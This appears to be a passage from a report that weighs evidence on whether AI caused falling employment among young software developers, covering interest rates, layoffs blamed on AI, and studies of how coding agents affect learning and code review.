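ChatGPT appeared in the same year that interest rates rose, the pandemic boom in technology hiring ended and a US tax change took effect. Remote work had also become common. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several of these changes as alternative explanations by comparing occupations that were equally affected by a given change but differ in their exposure to AI. The table shows how far employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell relative to the least exposed fifth. These estimates use firms with records going back to 2018, and the intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

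| Allowing for | Gap | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 points | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make it more expensive to fund projects that pay off years later, including a lot of software. SIEPR cites two papers that found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI fell after rates began to rise but before ChatGPT's release. This timing is strong evidence against AI having caused the whole decline, as is the fact that the models of 2022 could not have replaced many junior developers.

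Interest rates have since stabilised and fallen, yet the gap has kept widening. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls in response to such criticism, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024. SIEPR considers an effect of AI more plausible from that point. The table's first control provides weaker evidence than it appears to, because it measures sensitivity to interest rates mainly from their past effects on goods-producing industries.

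**Pandemic over-hiring.** The position of young workers in exposed jobs, relative to those in less exposed jobs, improved by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has worsened by about 30 points since. A return to normal after the pandemic boom can explain the first 13 points of that fall, but not the remaining 17, which took exposed workers below where they had been in 2018 and 2019. The boom lasted longer for developers, with job adverts peaking only in 2022, so over-hiring probably explains more of the early fall among them than among exposed workers in general.

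Until 2022, a US company could deduct the full cost of developing software in the year it spent the money. After that, it had to spread the deduction over several years. A start-up with $1 million in sales and $1 million in developers' salaries had no taxable profit under the old rule but owed tax under the new one. Congress restored the immediate deduction for software developed in the US in July 2025, and the gap for young workers has widened since then.

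Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the tax rule can't be the main cause because the gap barely changes when they leave out computer occupations (from 19.3 to 19.0 points in the sample that starts in 2021) and shrinks only to 16.6 points when they leave out technology firms. This is a good argument about young office workers in general, but it can't show what happened to developers, because the test excludes them. The tax rule also made developers more expensive relative to other staff, so it could account for part of the slowdown that Crane and Soto found.

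**Offshoring and remote work.** If a job can be done from home, a company may also be able to move it to a cheaper country. Remote teams may also hire fewer beginners, who learn more slowly without colleagues nearby. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found, in data from online professional profiles, that AI exposure no longer predicted the fall in junior hiring once they controlled for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on payroll records and found the opposite. AI exposure still predicted the fall, but the link with remote work weakened.

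The two data sets also define "junior" differently, one by role and the other by age, and nobody has yet explained why they disagree. The payroll study finds a gap even in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, where offshoring is an unlikely cause. Offshoring could still be a cause for developers, whose work is easy to move abroad.

Controlling for education reduces the gap most. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic's disruption of schooling may have left some students less well prepared. But AI may also be best at what people learn from textbooks, so controlling for education may remove some of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the gap as a range of 9 to 18 points.

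The age pattern is weaker evidence for AI's effect than it first appears, because any hiring freeze could produce it. When firms stop hiring, people who already have jobs keep them and people leaving university can't get in, so an interest-rate shock could also hurt young workers more than experienced ones. Exposed jobs usually require a degree, so new entrants are usually 22 or older, and a freeze affects this age group most. In reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

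Interest rates and the end of the boom probably started the decline in employment among young developers. AI is a more convincing explanation for why it continued after 2024, but no study has isolated how much of the decline AI caused. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their results descriptive and say they cannot yet determine the cause.

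### Britain and Denmark

SIEPR cites a British study by Klein Teeselink (2025) that also found negative effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs. This makes it less likely that the US tax rule alone explains the decline, but Britain also had rising interest rates and a shift to remote work.

Danish researchers linked records of workers and firms to data on who had adopted AI. They found that workers' tasks and use of time had changed, but not their employment, hours or earnings. Denmark's unusually complete records make the result more credible. However, the 2025 study mostly reflects the chatbots of earlier years, not agents.

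The Global Recruiter's *Tech "Job-pocalypse" Exaggerated says CodeYourFuture* (2026) reports a survey of British employers in which 48% planned to employ more developers over the next two years and 38% planned to employ the same number. Another 7% had frozen hiring and 4% planned cuts. At 71% of the firms, code was being written faster than teams could understand it, and 64% expected that some companies would have to rehire engineers. CodeYourFuture trains people for technology jobs, so it has an interest in good news about demand. The firms' plans to hire developers also may not include beginners.

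### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor examined three well-known rounds of job cuts from 2026:

- In February the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made smaller teams possible and pointed to the better models of late 2025. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure, and a data scientist there described "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.
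- In April Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, mainly cited AI, which he said wrote 65% of new code. An investor had been campaigning for lower costs, and Snap has lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. Some 150 of the cuts fell on various roles in one division, augmented reality, instead of on programmers across the company.
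- In May Intuit, which makes accounting software, cut 3,000 jobs while signing deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. The press connected the two. Its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company had too many layers of management.

Narayanan and Kapoor call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway. They say every such story they examined about software engineers turned out to be wrong in the same way. The evidence is strongest for Intuit, which itself denied a link between AI and its layoffs. At Block, both accounts could be partly true. Having too many employees would give the company a reason to cut, and better models may have persuaded its founder that it could do so safely.

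Companies rarely cite AI in official layoff filings. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that report mass layoffs to tick a box if AI played a part. In the first full year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had, accounting for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers, or 0.2%.

In one survey, 59% of US hiring managers said they stress AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than money trouble. Companies get no such benefit from ticking the AI box on the New York labour department's form, and doing so may bring bad publicity. Public announcements therefore probably overstate AI's role, and the New York filings may understate it. The filings also don't count junior developers whom companies never hired.

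Many firms cut jobs before AI can do the work. In a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39% had made smaller ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. Some of the executives who reported cuts in anticipation of AI may be AI washing, or blaming AI for cuts they made for other reasons. But if an executive lays off 50 people expecting an agent to replace them, those people lost their jobs because of AI, even if the agent never works well enough to do so.

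Cuts of this kind depend on what executives believe about AI, so they can come before the technology justifies them and may be reversed. They also complicate the argument about timing, since AI could reduce hiring before models were good enough to replace anyone. Stanford HAI found that a third of organisations expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, with software engineering among the areas where they expected the largest cuts. In nearly every area, they expected larger cuts than they had already seen.

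### Timing and the newest agents

If AI causes the employment gap for young workers, the gap should grow faster as models improve. The evidence on this is mixed. Fortune (2026) reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs highly exposed to AI fell by 2.8% in the year to April 2024 and by more than 4% a year since, which is consistent with the improvement in models.

There is no sign that the gap began to widen faster again when agents spread. It reached 15% in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT appeared, and 19% in June 2026, 11 months later. It widened by about 0.47 percentage points a month in the first period and 0.36 in the second. Rounding and changes to the data make this comparison rough, but a large extra effect of agents on young workers' jobs would probably be visible.

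Tech Times UK reports that the share of GitHub pull requests involving agents more than tripled in the year to October 2026. Demand for developers recovered over roughly the same period, and adverts for them rose. Job titles that mention AI accounted for 37% of the growth in adverts in the year to May. This suggests that companies are not replacing developers on a large scale, but it is consistent with a shift towards experienced people who can direct agents.

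The payroll data end in June 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and the latest official pay figures are from May 2025. Hiring also changes slowly in response to new models. If the ticket company makes offers to graduates in the winter and they start the following autumn, a decision prompted by the models of November 2026 will first appear in payroll records in late 2027.

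## Which skills the work will require

Most of the recent growth in job adverts for developers has been for senior roles. Senior developers increasingly direct agents and check the agents' code, but they learned to do this by writing code themselves. If agents now write most of the code, it is unclear how the next generation of developers will learn these skills.

### Where developers' time goes

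Developers spend only part of their week writing code. In *Time Warp* (2025), developers put coding at about 11% of their time, slightly less than communication and meetings (12%), with debugging at 9%, designing new systems at 6% and code review at 5%. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) put writing code at 29%, meetings at 17%, debugging at 14% and running tests at 10%. The difference between the surveys isn't evidence that coding time has grown, because they asked different people about different lists of activities.

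*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed the same 95 engineers, all of whom used AI, in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Of these, 82% said AI had reduced the time they spent writing code. On average, they reported spending more time on only one of six tasks, code review. They felt more productive, but said their concentration and mental load had got worse.

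Developers don't notice every change in how they work, though. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, examined two years of logs from the code editors of 400 AI users and 400 non-users. The AI users wrote much more code, but also deleted much more and switched more often between activities. In a separate survey, 62 developers reported higher productivity and little other change.

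Engineers who use agents also have to give them instructions. According to the interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers working on a company's main product usually gave agents small, well-defined tasks that took about a minute or less. One developer let an agent run for 20 to 25 minutes when building prototypes. Some developers also had agents draft and check product requirements.

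*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (November 2026) reported a survey at one company that asked where people lost time when they used agents. Of 67 answers, 49% mentioned wrong or poor output, 21% writing prompts and steering the agent, and 18% checking the results. Technical staff were more likely to say agents had lowered their mental load (51%) than raised it (31%), the opposite of what Vella and Blincoe found with earlier tools.

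### More reviews, fewer comments

The most detailed records of the shift to review come from a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers until April 2026, when it roughly reached the target. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting. The company undid or fixed merged changes at about the same rate as before.

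The records also suggest that directing agents is a skill that improves with practice. A developer's output of pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, with no clear jump after new models came out. The lack of a jump conflicts with the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, in which gains rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 arrived. The company's logs don't record which model people used, so a gradual switch to better models could look like the effect of practice.

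### What developers and employers expect

In *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), 70% of respondents used AI several times a week to complete or generate code, but 36% used it that often to fix bugs and 25% to test. Respondents expected to become reviewers and coordinators of AI, and one feared that "all we will have left are the slow and tedious parts".

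Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect that engineers will spend more time deciding what to build. This is plausible, but the time records so far show a much clearer shift towards review than towards design or talking to users.

Job adverts give little support to the idea that directing AI will become a separate profession. *Prompt Engineer* (2025) examined 20,662 LinkedIn adverts for data and AI roles in April 2025 and found only 72 for prompt engineers. Communication made up 21.9% of the requirements in those 72, more than prompt design (18.7%). The sample did not cover ordinary software developers, and a single month's adverts can't show a trend.

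### Learning an unfamiliar library with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of what developers learn when AI helps them with something new. The 52 participants had more than a year of Python experience, and most were professional or freelance programmers. None had used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once.

Half of the participants could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and writing a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

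In Shen and Tamkin's research at Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on debugging. AI users were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone with AI finished, but four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

People who worked without AI probably learned more about debugging because they had more of it to do. They ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for people who used AI.

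Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they worked:

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
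| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, similar to people without AI. The 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations may therefore preserve learning, but the groups are very small, and participants chose how to use the assistant. People who ask how something works may learn more anyway.

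The trial lasted about an hour, and nobody needed Trio for their job afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require less thought from the user.

### Students who use agents

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web game. Some worked with an agent that edited their code. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code and had 20 minutes to add features without the agent.

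Students who used an agent built the first version of their code faster and more accurately, but understood it much less well. They did only slightly better at adding features, even though they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, the agent users did worse at adding features. Those who pasted in the assignment and automatically accepted the agent's edits tended to understand their code the least.

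*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off among 55 students. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on three programming tasks, compared with 69% for those with only web search. But the ChatGPT group scored lower when quizzed immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). Some questions were about details of the submitted code, so part of the gap may reflect poorer memory of that code rather than weaker programming skill.

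Results from longer courses are less negative. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 learners and found no significant effect on exam results. The estimate was a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47. But in three of the ten studies, students with AI could also use it in the exam, so those results don't measure what they could do without it.

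### Where future reviewers would come from

Shen and Tamkin worry that AI may stunt the skills people need to supervise it. Combined with the fall in young developers' employment, this leads to a broader argument:

1. Someone has to catch the mistakes in AI-written code, which requires skill at reading and debugging.
2. People have mostly learned these skills by writing code and fixing their own errors.
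3. Agents now do much of the writing, and companies employ fewer young developers.
4. Fewer people will therefore become experts, and companies will notice only years later.

Suppose developers at the ticket company need eight years before they can safely approve changes to the payment system. If the company cuts junior hiring from five a year to four in 2026, the number of new reviewers won't fall until 2034. It could then hire reviewers from a rival, unless the rival has also cut junior hiring. Each company has a reason to let others do the training, because a junior it trains may leave.

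The evidence for the first step is fairly good. In the trial by Balepur and colleagues, students with stronger coding skills better understood the code their agents wrote. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that only experienced developers became more productive in the study by Daniotti and colleagues.

The second step is less certain, because most of the experiments lasted only an hour or two. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so the study relied on likely signs, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs improved slightly less, with each standard deviation increase in these signs associated with a rating gain smaller by about 6% of the average gain.

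There was no significant link among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Yao suggests that these users practised with AI instead of letting it do their practice for them. But the measure is ambiguous, because very good programmers also solve many problems at the first attempt.

### Why there may be no shortage

AI can help people learn, in addition to doing work for them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher than the others on a test taken without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

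How much people learn also depends on the tool's design. In a school mathematics trial that Yao cites, an ordinary ChatGPT interface lowered later exam grades by 17%, while a version that gave hints did not. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes building teaching into coding agents. But it is difficult to get people to use such features, since the students in the study by Balepur and colleagues preferred the agent even though they said they understood less. A junior developer with a deadline has even more reason to let the agent do the work.

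The skills that developers need may also change. Few developers can read the machine code that their programs are translated into, because compilers, the software that translates them, are so reliable. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering exact commands to matter less than designing systems. But unlike a compiler, which follows fixed rules, an agent has to guess when its instructions are incomplete, so someone still has to check its guesses.

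A more radical reply is that agents will review the code. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can already do everything human reviewers do at lower cost, and that people asked to review AI code tend to approve it without examining it closely. In his proposal, developers would specify the work and coordinate agents. People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible.

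Monperrus presents no new data, but the company that He and colleagues studied offers some support for Monperrus's argument. It relied more on automated review without having to undo more changes. However, it could undo only the mistakes it noticed, and design flaws can stay hidden for years. An agent may also miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, which is why Monperrus suggests requiring several different models to agree.

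The proposal would also leave people with the hardest reviews while removing the routine ones they could practise on. Monperrus suggests pair programming and mentoring to teach what people used to learn from review.

The outcome depends largely on timing. In the ticket company example, a shortage takes eight years to appear, while the length of checkable tasks that agents can finish has grown from one hour to 27 hours in less than two years. If agents become as reliable at judging designs as they are at checkable tasks, the missing experts may not matter much. If that progress stalls, companies will lack experts they need because they didn't train them.

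### Coding tests and public projects as evidence of skill

Suppose the ticket company asks applicants to write the function `can_transfer` at home. People who couldn't program used to usually fail this test. Now almost anyone can submit a working function, so the test no longer separates good applicants from bad ones. Similarly, in the trial by Balepur and colleagues, students with stronger coding skills did better on the first task when they used the limited chatbot, but not when they used the agent.

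Public projects have a similar problem. *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025) studied developers on the open-source projects of listed US companies before and after Copilot's launch in 2022. It compared those working in programming languages that AI handles well, such as Python, with those using other languages.

AI raised coding activity by about 9% more among senior developers than among junior ones. Juniors turned to more original projects, which Ye interprets as looking for work that still shows their ability. Juniors more exposed to AI also became 1.44 percentage points more likely to change employer in a given quarter. Among those who moved, the more innovative tended to get better positions, while those who mainly wrote code tended to get worse ones.

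Ye found no such effect on moves within a company. This supports the signalling explanation, because an employer already knows how good its own developers are without looking at their public code. But Ye counts developers as "junior" if they had spent less than the median time on GitHub, and the average in the sample was more than seven years, so many of them were not beginners. The study also covers the years before agents.

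Ye reports that some employers, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, have restricted the use of AI in interviews. These restrictions are hard to enforce remotely. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about 35% and 25% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

Another option is to test what applicants will do at work. Practitioners in *Coding With AI* (2025) want interviews to test code review. For example, an applicant could use AI to write `can_transfer` and then explain what happens if two people try to transfer the same ticket at once.

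### What courses and employers have changed

Some universities now let students use AI but make them show that they understand the result. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a course in which an AI system questions each student about their own program for 16 minutes. The scores separated students whom the course's ordinary tests could not tell apart. They were unrelated to the quality of the submitted code but matched how students were doing across their degree. The team has not yet compared the system with human examiners.

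*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes an introductory computer science course that let students use AI freely and interviewed them about their code. Exam scores did not differ significantly from those of earlier classes, which suggests that allowing AI did no large harm but brought no clear gain.

Assignment grades are less informative. In *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026), grades stayed about the same over several years as AI use grew, but students could resubmit their work until it passed the tests.

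Teaching students how to use AI changes their habits more easily than their results. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 431 programming students to one of four kinds of short instruction on using AI to learn, from a two-sentence reminder to a longer exercise. The share of prompts aimed at learning rose by 8 to 51 percentage points. The gains were larger with more active instruction and lasted at least six weeks. Final exam results did not differ between the groups.

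There is much less evidence on training at work. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), 15 developers at one organisation wrote better prompts after an hour with an AI tutor. The study did not measure whether they remembered what they had learned or wrote better software afterwards.
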